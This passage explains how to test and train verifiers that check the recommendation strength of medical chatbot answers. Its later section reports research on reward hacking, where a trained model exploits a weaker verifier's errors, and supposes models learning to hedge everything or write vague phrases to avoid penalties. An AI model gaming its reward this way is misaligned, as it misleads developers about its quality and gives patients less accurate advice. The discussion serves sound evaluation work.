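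When the chatbot improves, a smaller share of the same verifier's alarms are correct. Maida and colleagues repeated their test after instructing GPT-5 to consider the strength of the recommendation and its evidence, and to word its answer to match. The number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56 out of 59. That would cut the share of answers with inflated wording from about 25% to 5%, and the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 86% to 49%.

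The 4% is itself a count of alarms from an imperfect judge. If that judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, its flags on 4.2% of claims would imply a true rate of

(4.2% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 2.5%.

Nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity or specificity for this label, so the true rate could be lower or higher than that.

### Building a test set

A random sample of answers is a poor way to measure sensitivity. If 4% of claims are inflated, clinicians would have to label 1,000 claims to find about 40 inflated ones. Developers can instead write test items that change one thing at a time. The invented examples below start from a conditional recommendation that "clinicians might offer the drug to adults with severe migraine".

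| Version in the answer | What it tests | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Clinicians should offer the drug to adults with severe migraine." | Only the modal verb changes | Overstated |
| "For adults with severe migraine, the drug is one option that doctors can discuss." | The words change but the strength doesn't | Match |
| "Clinicians might offer the drug to adults with migraine." | The verb stays but the population widens | Population too wide |
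| "The drug might help adults with severe migraine." | "Might" stays but the advice disappears | Recommendation missing |
| "Clinicians should not offer the drug to adults with severe migraine." | The direction changes | Conflict |

Tests of the verifier must include paraphrases that keep the guideline's strength, because a verifier that flags every change of wording would score perfectly on minimal pairs alone. *ARCagent* (2026) compared ways of scoring 50 medical answers that three medical graduate students had also rated. The average score was 83.3% from the students, 83.1% from an LLM judge and 73.2% from a keyword method, whose shortfall was largest for models that paraphrased the guideline. The LLM judge and the students could still have disagreed about many individual answers, since two raters can differ on these and have the same average.

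The set should include every grade, advice for and against, and changes towards both stronger and weaker wording. It should have extra items for Class 2b, where GPT-4o-mini made most of its errors in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*. The originals could come from that study's AHA recommendations. Some items should have no recommendation or no printed grade, so that developers can see whether the verifier ever returns "cannot tell".

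Written items tend to be tidier than real answers, so the developer also needs a large sample of real answers to estimate the false alarm rate. A measured specificity of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 correct claims, but more than 4 points with 100, which is too wide to distinguish 95% from 99%.

Clinicians have to label the real answers, and their agreement, which varies a great deal with the task, limits how good the verifier can be shown to be. Maida and colleagues' three experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.912. They knew each recommendation's grade and had a coding guide that counted "should" as too assertive for a weak recommendation, which probably made agreement easier. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three raters judged whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty,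 and their kappa was only 0.64. One rater approved 70% of the answers and another 52%. All four LLM judges in that study approved more answers than the stricter clinician, so a verifier built on them might let too much pass.

Figures for LLM judges are only meaningful when compared with human figures for the same task. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared with kappas.

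Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two labels are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance).

Quadratically weighted kappa counts a one-level disagreement as 1 and a two-level disagreement as 4. In Zhang and colleagues' human check, the first annotator disagreed with the judge on 6 of 70 items and with the second annotator also on 6. The ordinary kappas are almost equal, at 0.858 and 0.853. The weighted kappas differ more, at 0.911 and 0.858, because all six disagreements with the judge were between neighbouring labels, while one of the six between the annotators was two levels apart ("fully supported" and "neither").

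Weighted kappa suits recommendation strength because the grades have an order, but "insufficient evidence" has no place in that order, so developers should report accuracy on those items separately. The usual weights also treat overstatement and understatement alike. A verifier that misses every understatement could still have a fairly high kappa if the test set contains few of them.

### Training a chatbot on the verifier's verdicts

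Developers could also use the verifier to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can then learn to exploit any mistake the verifier makes consistently.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this with medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to satisfy lists of criteria, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Three stronger models checked the results but took no part in the training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of those three on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

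That difference grew once training began. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the verifier were rejected by all three checkers. The share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once its judgments are used to train a model.

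Across the medical and science experiments, 16.6% of the wrongly credited answers made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion required, which resembles a strength error. A strength verifier with that weakness would reward "take aspirin" even when the guideline attached a condition.

Even with the better verifier, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed overall quality without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A chatbot trained only to match the strength of the guideline's wording could likewise get worse at anything the verifier doesn't check.

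How much verifier errors harm training may depend on how often the model initially gives wrong answers that still earn a reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports simulations in which correctness fell throughout training when the initial share of such answers was 50%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and improved when it was 10%. Before training, a developer could therefore have clinicians read a sample of the answers that the verifier scores highly.

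No study seems to have trained a model against a check on recommendation strength, so the likely effects can only be inferred. A model might copy phrases such as "may be reasonable", which match the guideline's key but give a patient little information. If the verifier penalised only overstatement, the model could avoid every penalty by hedging everything. Under the gap rule, it could also learn to write vague phrases such as "this is a good choice", which overlap with every grade. Giving no reward for "cannot tell" would remove the incentive to be vague, and penalising understatement would discourage the model from hedging everything.

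Research on general training suggests pressure in the opposite direction. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with confident words 0.82, and statements with hedges −1.86. The human ratings were also biased against hedges, but they did not favour confident words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favoured answers with high stated confidence.

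LLM judges can have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that they marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, but people judging a sample of 100 answers did not. These three studies are old, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a developer who adds a strength check to ordinary preference training should expect the two rewards to conflict on weak recommendations, where the faithful answer is hedged.

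A reward can discourage both overstated and understated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained models to state how confident they were and combined the usual reward for a correct answer with a Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model loses 0.81 if it says 90% and is wrong, or if it says 10% and is right. Training improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

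A strength check could similarly subtract the squared gap, or a penalty based on the harm the error could do, whether the advice was too strong or too weak. The mathematical guarantee behind the Brier score wouldn't apply, though, because Class 2b isn't a probability that the advice is correct. Developers would have to test the result with a different verifier and with clinicians, since the verifier that supplied the reward would miss the same errors again. Before training with this reward, they should try changing the prompt, because Maida and colleagues corrected most of GPT-5's unsuitable wording with two sentences there.
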